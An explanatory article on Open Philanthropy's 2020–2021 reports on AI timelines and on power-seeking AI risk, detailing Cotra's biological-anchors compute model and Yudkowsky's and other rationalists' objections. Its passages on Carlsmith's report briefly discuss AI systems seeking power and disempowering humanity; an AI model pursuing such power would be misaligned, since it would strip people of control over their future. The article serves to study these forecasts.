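# Open Philanthropy's Reports on AI Timelines and AI Risk, and the Rationalist Objections to Their Method

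## The funder, the critics and what they disagree about

In 2020 and 2021, two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaking organisation, released long reports on the future of artificial intelligence. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power over people will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and other members of the rationalist community, a loose movement with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI, objected to both reports. They thought Cotra's date was too late and Carlsmith's risk estimate was too low. They also thought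 nobody should trust this kind of reasoning, whatever figure it produced.

### A grantmaker that wanted numbers

Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of GiveWell, which publishes detailed estimates of how much good particular charities do, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. The two reports and most of the debate about them date from the years under the old name. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, and traced its work on AI safety back to 2015. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) guessed that it held most of the money in that field, so an error in its view of AI could influence a good deal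 of other people's work.

A funder of AI safety has no outcome to count in the way that a funder of bed nets can count malaria deaths, because the case for the cause rests on how likely a catastrophe is and how soon the systems that might cause it will exist. Coefficient Giving concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less helpful for such goals, and that it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. Rough estimates can still matter for larger choices. For example, a scholarship programme whose students do their first useful research after eight years is a poor way to prepare for a system five years away. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, described AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will be able to do various things that people do) as "decision-relevant" for the organisation's grants.

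From about 2019 a team called Worldview Investigations did this work. In his farewell post of November 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith recalls an early summary of the team's hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Cotra's report came under "soon" and Carlsmith's under "bad". Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* also lists Carlsmith's report on the brain's computing power and two reports by Tom Davidson: one on "semi-informative priors" (2021), which used the history of other technologies to estimate when AI would arrive, and one on "takeoff speeds" (2023), which estimated how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them.

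Open Philanthropy modelled its reports on GiveWell's public write-ups. Carlsmith says the team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the staff could follow it, then either agree or tell them where it went wrong. Later the organisation paid for criticism directly, through an essay contest for arguments that could change its views on the timeline to transformative AI and the level of catastrophic risk. Schukraft (2023) announced the winners from 135 entries.

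Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years before he left in 2024. In 2016 he argued that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and he later became the chief public defender of Cotra's method. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) called the method the biggest input to his own thinking about timelines, apart from his trust in other people's judgement. Cotra was a senior research analyst when she wrote the report. She led the organisation's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and now works on loss-of-control risks at METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, joined full-time at the start of 2019 and later led the Worldview Investigations team. He left at the end of October 2025 for Anthropic, where he went to help design the character of the company's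 Claude models.

Formally, neither author spoke for Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked readers not to pass her graphs around because the conclusions did not yet reflect an "institutional view", and the organisation has since written that it has no such view. Yudkowsky (2025) gives this little weight in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He recalls staff telling him that the two reports represented the outlook behind funding decisions, and he suspects that the organisation's position helped to keep out views he considers saner.

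### The critics

"Rationalist" here is the name that many readers of LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded in 2009, use for themselves, and is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz. They share an interest in how human reasoning goes wrong, probability as a guide to belief, and AI. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which was studying how to make very capable AI safe well before most universities or companies took an interest. Soares became its executive director in 2015 and later its president. Both men think building AI much more intelligent than people would probably lead to disaster, whereas Carlsmith put the risk at about 5%.

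The two camps overlapped. Cotra posted her draft on LessWrong and asked for comments, and one reader there called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. MIRI sought funding from Open Philanthropy, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2025 post recalls that Soares was one of the expert reviewers of Carlsmith's report. Yudkowsky published his long attack on Cotra's method in December 2021. Alexander, a prominent rationalist, described the response on Yudkowsky's own site as "pretty negative" and ended up giving Cotra's report a modest amount of credit. The objections covered here are therefore those of Yudkowsky, Soares and the people who side with them, and some of the best replies came from other rationalists.

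### Some ideas that both sides take for granted

A FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation, such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.7. FLOP measures a total amount of computing work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a machine's speed. By Carlsmith's figures, the V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) puts the training of the language model GPT-3, the most advanced AI of that year, at about 10²³ FLOP. A single V100 at full speed would have needed 10⁹ seconds, or a little over thirty years, to train GPT-3.

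Training is the stage in which a system learns, and it takes far more computation than using the system afterwards. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and uses about 10¹⁰ on each picture, a billion times less. Cotra set out to estimate the first of these numbers, called "training compute", for transformative AI.

Carlsmith found it plausible that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to match what the brain can do. The upper figure is ten thousand times the lower, but such a wide range matters less in a forecast built on exponential growth. If the compute available to AI developers grows tenfold every three years, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the forecast date by three years.

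Numbers like these usually come from a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses to approximate a quantity that nobody can measure directly. In Alexander's simple version for the brain, about 10¹⁵ synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) each fire about once a second and do about one FLOP per firing, for a total of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Any of the three guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten, but the hope is that they won't all be too high or all be too low.

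Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2052, meaning that she thought it as likely as not to have arrived by then. Saying that she "predicted 2052" leaves out the wide range of her forecast, which gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2031 and about a 20% chance of arrival after 2100.

Carlsmith's report depends on conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true, written P(B|A). Suppose that the chance of rain on Saturday is 30%, and that the organisers of a match will call it off half the time if it rains. The chance of rain and a cancelled match is then

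P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Suppose also that the organisers cancel 20% of all matches, whatever the weather. Using that figure by mistake would give 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, less than half the right answer. The rule is undisputed, but it gives the right result only if each later number assumes that the earlier events have happened. The probabilities in both reports are subjective levels of confidence, as Carlsmith says of his own, not frequencies that a weather service could compile.

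### Two disputes

Yudkowsky's 2025 post cites Cotra's report as an example of bad timelines and Carlsmith's as an example of bad reasoning about ruin. These two complaints have little to do with each other.

The dispute with Cotra is over whether a quantity from biology, such as the computation that a brain performs, is useful evidence about when AGI will arrive. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Most of the critics prefer this term to "transformative AI", which describes an effect on the world rather than an ability.) In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Yudkowsky argues that biological quantities are not useful evidence for this.

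Critics of Carlsmith's report question whether splitting an event into stages, giving each stage a probability and multiplying the probabilities produces too low a number. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Six stages at 60% each come to about 5%, while six at 90% come to 53%, so a mild reluctance to give high probabilities can greatly lower the result. This objection is about how people judge stages one at a time and doesn't involve biology, so a reader could share it and still think Cotra's method is sound.

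The disputes overlap at one point, Carlsmith's first premise that it will be possible and affordable to build the dangerous kind of AI by 2070. A timeline forecast bears directly on that premise.

Both reports also contain more than guesses multiplied together. Cotra's is a computational model, written in Python, with inputs such as the price of computing and the speed at which algorithms improve. She published a notebook and a spreadsheet with it, so a reader who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the date changes, as Alexander did with several. Carlsmith's report is mostly prose. It discusses the incentives to build such systems, the difficulty of controlling their objectives and the chances of correcting a failure, and it gives his six probabilities only in the final section before the appendix. Carlsmith calls the resulting estimate "highly-unstable" and says that his main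 hope was to lay out the arguments so that people could debate them. He added the appendix to guard against some of the problems with assigning probabilities to a multi-step argument.

Anyone with a better figure for algorithmic progress can rerun Cotra's model and see how the forecast changes. Carlsmith's report offers no such procedure, so a reader persuaded that he underrates commercial pressure must still decide how many percentage points that is worth. But even if his multiplication is flawed, that does not undermine the arguments in the earlier sections.

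### Scoring the method and the answer

Objecting to a forecast's method is different from objecting to its answer, since either can be right when the other is wrong. In his 2026 article, Alexander judges most of the premises in Cotra's report correct but its central date about twenty years too late. If he is right, the report's method was largely sound even though its answer was badly off, and Yudkowsky was wrong to reject the method but right to expect AI sooner.

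Yudkowsky made both kinds of objection, and Alexander separates them. Yudkowsky's arguments that brains are no guide to what AI needs and that new approaches to AI arrive unpredictably mostly add uncertainty, making both early and late dates more plausible. His claim that Cotra's date is too late needs separate support, and he offered some. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses that people had pointed out to him. He still found the method useful because he wanted it to limit the range of plausible dates more than to pick one.

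Readers can also start checking Cotra's forecast sooner than Carlsmith's. They can compare her assumptions about spending and algorithms with what happened after 2020, without waiting for her median date. Carlsmith's estimate is much harder to check. If no catastrophe happens by 2070, the true risk could still have been 5% or 40%, and if one does, a disempowered humanity will be unable to assess his estimate. Until then, readers can judge it only by the quality of the reasoning, other forecasters' views, and whether events make his separate premises more or less likely.

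## How the biological anchors model arrives at a date

For every year up to 2100, Cotra's model compares the computation that it would take to train a transformative model with the computation that the most ambitious developer could afford. Compute serves as a proxy for progress in general. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to the report, describes it as a key bottleneck that has the advantage of being measurable. The calculation has five steps:

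1. Form a probability distribution over the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower that requirement each year, to allow for better algorithms.
3. Project how many FLOP a dollar will buy.
4. Project the largest sum that any developer will spend on a single training run.
5. Multiply the results of steps 3 and 4 to get the affordable compute in each year, and read off the probability that the requirement is no higher.

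Most of the report is about step 1, the only step that uses biology. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses "transformative" to mean a system that would raise the growth rate of the world economy about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. "2020 methods" means the network designs and learning algorithms of that year, plus whatever researchers could work out in another two to five years.

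Three of the model's six anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain and differ only in how long feedback takes to arrive during training. The other three are based on a human lifetime, the human genome and the whole of animal evolution.

### Networks the size of a brain

Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain, from Carlsmith's work, and supposed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, since human designs are probably less efficient than natural ones. Her formula for the cost of training is

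Training FLOP = F × H × N, where N = K × P^α.

F is the computation the model performs in one subjective second, which is the time it takes to do as much thinking as a person does in a second. Cotra's central value is 10¹⁶. P is the number of parameters, the numbers in a network that training adjusts. N is the number of examples the model must learn from, and it grows with P according to a scaling law, a pattern researchers have observed in existing systems. She put the exponent α at about 0.8, so a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples. H is the length of each example in subjective seconds.

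To estimate P, the number of parameters, Cotra began with the 1 to 100 FLOP that typical networks perform per parameter each time they run. A transformative model would have to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second to keep pace with human speech and reactions. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, this implies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra centred her distribution on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

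H, which she calls the effective horizon length, is how long a model must run before the training process can measure whether one version of it is better than another. A program that predicts the next word of a text gets a score after every word, so its horizon is about a second. The horizon is much longer for a system meant to learn an unfamiliar profession as quickly as a person does. Two versions might look equally promising for weeks, and it might take months on the job to show which one learns faster. All those months count as one example, and the model has to run throughout. Going from a horizon of one second to one of thirty days multiplies the computation needed for training by 2.6 million.

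Cotra worked through a smaller case, a model that can learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which makes the model larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's. With K at 1,700, training takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ hours of play and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (The calculation in the report has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but its answer matches 3 × 10⁹.) At 10¹⁷ FLOP to the dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020, training would cost $200 million, so she was not surprised that nobody had built such a model.

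The right horizon for a transformative model was her largest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

Cotra's case for a long horizon begins with the inefficiency of gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. It adjusts the parameters a little after each batch of examples and needs far more experience than a person does. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Cotra doubted that anyone would design by hand a learning algorithm close to human efficiency. She expected developers to use gradient descent to find a model with its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Natural selection seems to have produced the human version over very many generations, each lasting months or years, so she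 took the length of a generation as the natural first guess for H.

She also listed many ways to shorten the horizon. Human judges could reward behaviour that usually pays off later, much as parents praise a child for doing homework. A long decision might break down into short steps of reasoning that a model can learn separately. Skills that a model learns on short tasks might carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game DOTA had a horizon of about two minutes in a game that lasts around twenty, but it still beat strong players because its fast reflexes in combat made up for mediocre strategy.

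Real training would probably mix several horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed fraction of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of what is left goes to skills with a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Cotra began the project inclined to think that long horizons would account for most of the training computation, but finished it undecided.

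So she divided the range into three, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words. Short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. Medium horizons run from there to just under two weeks, with a median of nearly nine hours. Long horizons run from there to 32 years, with a median of about one year. The median training requirements are 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10³⁴ for medium and 10³⁸ for long.

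Multiplying the central values of the formula gives 2 × 10³⁸ for the long horizon, which is close to the report's median, but 2 × 10³² for the short horizon, which is twenty times the report's median. This method doesn't reproduce every figure because Cotra's notebook uses whole distributions for the inputs.

### A lifetime, a genome and the history of animals

The lifetime anchor has the simplest arithmetic. A child's brain does a certain amount of computation while its owner grows up, and at the end there is a person who can do useful work. If a learning algorithm were as efficient as a child, training would cost the same:

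10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

A billion seconds is about 32 years, which Cotra took as the time from infancy to peak productivity. Stopping at age eighteen would give about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a trivial difference on this scale. Either figure is surprisingly low, given that the largest training run of 2019, for a program called AlphaStar that plays the strategy game StarCraft, had already used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million.

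Cotra thought that machines learn less efficiently than children, so she raised the median by a factor of a thousand, to 10²⁷. GPT-3 had needed about a hundred lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with some knowledge of faces, language and physical objects that a machine would have to acquire. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised the project, had found that human technologies tend to cost between a thousand and a hundred thousand times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. By Cotra's own account, the choice of exactly a thousand was again somewhat arbitrary, and she added a long tail of higher values.

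The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but uses far fewer parameters. Evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and a human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information. Cotra set P to 7.5 × 10⁸ and the horizon to between one and 32 years, and got a median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

Cotra was sceptical that researchers could soon design such a compact network. It would have to perform millions of operations per parameter at each step, compared with one to a hundred for ordinary networks, and designing it might require understanding how genes build a brain. She took a looser reading more seriously, in which the genome indicates how much of a normal network's training has to involve long horizons, but she had evidence against that too. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so by this logic the video-game learner should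 have cost less than $3 million to train in 2020, but nobody had managed to train one for that amount.

At the top of the range is evolution. The earliest animals with neurons lived around 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For the computation going on at any one time, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm, whose nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at once:

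10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Seven billion human brains perform almost as much computation per second as all those worms, but humans have been numerous for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary history. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ and counts five anchors in total, while the report puts it at 10⁴¹ and counts six.

Cotra thought engineers could improve on evolution, for instance by using smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness, but she left the median unchanged. She had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She may also have undercounted by leaving out the computation needed to simulate the animals' DNA, and she called her decision not to lower the median an "easy fudge" to make up for that.

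### Combining the anchors

Before combining the distributions, Cotra removed the part that experience had already ruled out. If 10²³ FLOP were enough for transformative AI, some company would have stumbled on it, so she set the probability below that level to about zero. Between 10²³ and 10²⁷ she reduced it by a shrinking amount, because she reasoned that rich companies would have paid for such a training run if they had expected a large profit. She changed nothing above 10²⁷. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability, and its median rose to 10²⁸. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the other anchors hardly changed.

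Cotra set the weights by judgement, starting with the anchor that requires the most computation. She gave a 90% probability that the amount in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, since AlphaStar had used less computation than the ancestors imagined in that anchor used in a second, and it could do much more than a jellyfish. She gave 80% to the amount in the long-horizon anchor or less, regarding that anchor as a naive and cautious default. The medium horizon got the largest single share because she expected shortcuts to reduce a horizon of months to hours or days, but probably not to seconds.

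| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Requirement halves every | Median FLOP by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10³⁴ |
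| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 10³⁶ |
| More than any anchor implies | none given | 10% | – | – |

The last row covers the case in which all six anchors are too low. Cotra had no way to say how much compute would be enough in that case, so she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive before 2100. With her weights, this caps the forecast at 90%.

She described the weights as debatable and thought a reader could defend 25% for the last row, or a chance as low as a third that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute would work. The anchors' medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, so moving weight from one end of the table to the other can change the date considerably. Under her own weights, the three anchors requiring the least compute hold 35% and the medium horizon brings the total to 65%, so the median of the combined distribution falls in the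 medium-horizon range.

### From a quantity of FLOP to a year

Algorithmic progress (step 2) lowers the requirement. The main evidence came from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the best design needed about 44 times less, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months. Software for solving mixed integer programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem, had improved at a similar rate over two decades.

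Cotra assumed slower progress than this, with halving times of two to three and a half years. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, and many researchers could work directly on improving the score. Nobody could do that for a transformative model, because none existed. Improving one might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints the passage in which she makes these choices. She writes there that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of the model. She expected many readers to change her numbers, some of them towards faster progress. The error in this input later turned out to be the most consequential one in the model.

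Cotra also capped the gains from better algorithms, allowing the medium-horizon requirement to fall by at most a factor of a thousand. Halving every two years, the requirement reaches that limit in twenty years, so for much of the century better algorithms contribute little and the forecast depends on hardware and money.

For the price of compute (step 3), Cotra's template spreadsheet starts at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025. The cost of a FLOP then halves every two and a half years, up to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. The V100 chip gives a similar figure to the starting value. A $10,000 V100 running for three years at a third of its top speed, which is about the utilisation Cotra assumed, performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3 × 10¹⁷ per dollar of purchase price, before electricity and other costs.

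Spending (step 4) starts at $1 billion for the largest training run of 2025, a thousand times the cost of AlphaStar, and doubles every two years. It cannot exceed 1% of the output of the leading economy, which grows by 3% a year.

Those settings allow a rough calculation for 2040, ignoring any slowdown as the limits come near. By then, the price of compute has halved six times since 2025, so a dollar buys about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and spending has reached about $180 billion. The largest budget in the world therefore buys about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is more than ten times the short-horizon median but only about a sixth of the medium-horizon median, which has fallen to 3 × 10³¹. Cheaper hardware alone would close the medium-horizon gap in roughly another seven years. The long-horizon and evolution medians are still much higher.

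Each anchor is a wide distribution, so even an inadequate budget has some chance of being enough. The probability for a given year (step 5) is

P(affordable) = Σ wᵢ × P(requirement under anchor i ≤ budget),

where wᵢ is the weight of anchor i. Price, spending and the rate of algorithmic progress enter as single values. All the spread in the result comes from the uncertainty about the requirement.

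Cotra's best guesses give the forecast quoted earlier, from 10% by 2031 through a median near 2052 to almost 80% by 2100. She also ran the model with cautious and with aggressive inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* tabulates the results:

| Probability of transformative AI | Conservative inputs | Best guess | Aggressive inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

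The conservative inputs put the median at 2090, nearly forty years later than the best guess. In an analysis written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar treats the conservative and aggressive runs as roughly a 90% confidence interval for the median.

### What Cotra claimed for the dates

The model gives the probability that some project could afford the computation to train a transformative model with methods like those of 2020, provided that prices, spending and algorithms follow their usual course. This is not the same as the probability of transformative AI. Cotra expected the model's probability to be too high for a year as near as 2025, because developers with enough compute might still lack suitable data or have to test the system and satisfy regulators, and they would have only a few years to prepare. She expected it to be too low for a year like 2075, because by then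 somebody would probably have found an entirely different way to build such an AI.

Her report discusses that second possibility in a section titled "What if TAI is developed through a different path?", where TAI stands for transformative AI. Training one enormous model is only one of many routes. If it becomes affordable in a certain year, somebody may plausibly have succeeded by then, either by this route or by a cheaper one, which might not involve modern machine learning. The transition could also come from many separate technologies spread through the economy, with no single transformative model. Taken alone, the argument implies that the real probabilities are higher than the calculated ones. Karnofsky built on it when he read the result as a bound.

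Cotra did not go that far. She thought other distortions in the model pushed the opposite way, and concluded that it was most reasonable to treat the result as a rough central estimate, neither especially cautious nor especially bold. Some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that her probabilities were too low, partly because they put more weight on the anchors that implied less compute. She admitted that her judgement combined many considerations that a more careful analysis would have handled separately.

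The claim is weaker than the model's complexity might suggest, and weaker still because the report was a draft. When Cotra released it, she told readers that she had concentrated on the structure of the framework, that the estimates were "very much in flux", and that she had not pinned down many of the inputs. Still, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled the 2020 output as about a 15% chance by 2036, with a median of about 2050. She said this had been close to her overall view at the time, because other approaches to the question had given her little reason to move away from it.

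## The argument that biology-based forecasts never work

Yudkowsky answered Cotra in December 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue of about 20,000 words in which he debates imaginary versions of earlier forecasters and of Open Philanthropy. Another character, Humbali, keeps urging him to be less certain. The dialogue form makes it hard to see which claims depend on which, but he makes four main arguments, and a reader can accept some and reject others. He argues that forecasts of this kind have a bad record, that a brain's use of computation is poor evidence about an AI's, that Cotra's model has enough loosely constrained inputs to give any plausible date, and that her date is too late.

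### The record of earlier forecasts

The argument from history goes roughly like this:

1. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and predicted that computers would match it around 2010, bringing human-level AI. The computers came on time and the AI did not.
2. Around 2006 somebody else estimated the computation in the whole of evolution, at about 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. That figure was useless too.
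3. Cotra makes the same kind of inference from different biological quantities.
4. Her forecast will therefore probably fail in the same way.

Yudkowsky concedes that past failures justify only provisional doubt, since an author can sometimes correct the one mistake in a failed argument and end up with a sound one. He also includes a failed forecast of his own. In 1999, aged nineteen, he named 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity.

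The argument relies mostly on Moravec. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains that he began with the retina, whose function he could compare with computer-vision programs. Detecting edges and motion as the retina does would take about 10⁹ operations per second. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10¹³ for the whole brain, a hundredth of Cotra's central figure. He then plotted the falling cost of computing and extended the line.

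Readers disagree about what Moravec forecast for 2010. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Christiano and the essayist Gwern said that Yudkowsky had misread him. Christiano quoted what he took to be the source, a passage in which Moravec expects a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. From the surrounding text, Christiano judged that Moravec expected AI to transform the world somewhere between those two dates, with wide error bars. Gwern added that Moravec thought research could start in earnest only once researchers had cheap computing, and that results would take some time after that. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI timelines, skimmed the 1988 book, *Mind Children*, and found that Moravec predicted personal computers with human-equivalent computing power within forty years and machines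 that surpass people in every important way within fifty.

Moravec's later accounts support this reading. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, describes the 1988 forecast as humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers in forty years, which means about 2028. Yudkowsky suggested in reply to Gwern that Moravec might have revised his argument after watching another ten years go by. But the forty years were already in the 1988 book. The larger revisions came earlier:

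| When Moravec made the forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10¹² | Crash programme costing billions | 10 |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer | 20 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 personal computer | 40 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 personal computer | 30 to 40 |

The two shortest forecasts assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme or the weapons laboratories, but nobody funded one. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec gives a still later date, 2050, for robots that begin to rival human intelligence.

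The 1988 book predicted hardware progress very well. By Carlsmith's figures for the V100 chip, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2020, so if a FLOP counts as one of Moravec's operations, the computing power was available ten years earlier than he predicted. Gwern (2026), in questions drafted for an interview with Moravec, calls the prediction "remarkably accurate" and refers to Moravec's "vindication".

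The evolution-based estimate adds little to the record. Yudkowsky does not name its author, admits that he has forgotten the exact figure, and gives no date that has since passed. Karnofsky suspected that whoever made it had meant an upper limit. That leaves one forecast with published numbers, and whether it failed depends on how one reads it. Christiano also objected that nobody can say a method has never worked without comparing it to another, and he thought Moravec's views looked more reasonable in hindsight than those Yudkowsky held ten years later. Another commenter, habryka, replied that people can usefully point out a bad method before they can describe a good one.

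### If AGI arrives around 2030

Suppose that Moravec meant 2010 to 2020, as Yudkowsky's reading implies once it allows for some error, and that AGI arrives in 2030. Moravec would then have been ten to twenty years early in a forecast made 42 years before the event. The 2030 date is not far-fetched. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better ones, to begin in 2027.

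Karnofsky considers Moravec's forecast impressive for a technology that nobody had a plan for building. He compares it with what most people thought at the time, that human-level AI was far off and could be ignored. He also points out that the sooner someone expects AGI, the better Moravec's forecast looks, and Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner than Karnofsky does. Yudkowsky thinks the right answer in 1988 was "I don't know."

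How Moravec's forecast compares with a sceptic's depends on how sure he was. A sceptic in 1988 who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a century, spread evenly, would have given each decade 5%. A forecaster with a bell curve centred on 2015 and a standard deviation of fifteen years would have given 16% to the decade from 2025 to 2035, three times as much. With a standard deviation of five years, the same forecaster would have given it only 2%, and the sceptic would have done better. Yudkowsky notes that almost nobody attached probabilities to such dates in those years, so Moravec can't be scored exactly. Still, "never works" is a harsh description of a forecast that could beat the sceptic's by three to one.

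A good date for AGI is limited evidence for the method that produced it. Yudkowsky would expect anyone with real insight into the timing of AGI to get some nearer events right as well. Moravec does worse on that test. He matched the brains of various animals to the rising power of computers and derived four generations of robots, a decade apart, with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. He expected versatile household robots by 2010 and humanlike reasoning last. Instead, programs that write fluent essays and working code arrived well before a robot that could look after a house.

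He was also wrong about how the machines would work. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article about a recent interview with him, Moravec thinks AI is broadly on the course he predicted. But he had expected engineers to program its abilities module by module, and did not foresee that neural networks would develop them from data. His estimate covered the computation needed to run a mind, but not the far greater amount needed to train one. If AGI arrives around 2030, he will have been right that cheap computing had to come first, and partly lucky about how long the rest would take.

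### Platt's law

The writer Charles Platt said, half-jokingly, that forecasts always put strong AI about thirty years away. Yudkowsky cites the novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993, probably with Platt in mind, that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". Cotra's median of 2052 was 32 years away when she released her report. Yudkowsky suspects that forecasters settle on thirty years because it sounds reasonable, whatever method they use.

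The research group AI Impacts had compiled a set of dated predictions against which Platt's law could be checked. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Matthew Barnett drew Platt's line across a chart of them and thought the law had held up well for something half in jest. Karnofsky doubted that a real trend line would lie close to it. Barnett then fitted one by ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line to a set of points, and agreed that the match was poor. On that trend, Cotra's date should have been more than thirty years away. Least squares is sensitive to extreme values, and the law looked better when Barnett left out every prediction later than 2100, a choice he admitted was arbitrary. The median forecast was then 25 years ahead. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, put the median at about 35 years for predictions since 1994.

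In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander separates two weaker versions of the law. The first is that the average predicted date moves forward by about a year every year. He finds this roughly true from 1960 to the present, but not clearly true after 1980. The second is that predictions average about thirty years away. This fits Barnett's trimmed data fairly well, but any set of predictions has an average, so the figure alone does not show that anyone made a mistake.

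If forecasts made in different years all put AGI thirty years away, most of them must be wrong, but that does not show which ones. If AGI arrives in 2030, everyone who said "thirty years" in 2000 was correct. Karnofsky similarly argues that "a few decades" has been a good answer for the last few decades on his view of timelines, and more so on Yudkowsky's. Moravec, the main example in the case against biological forecasts, does not fit the pattern, since his forecasts went from ten years to twenty to forty.

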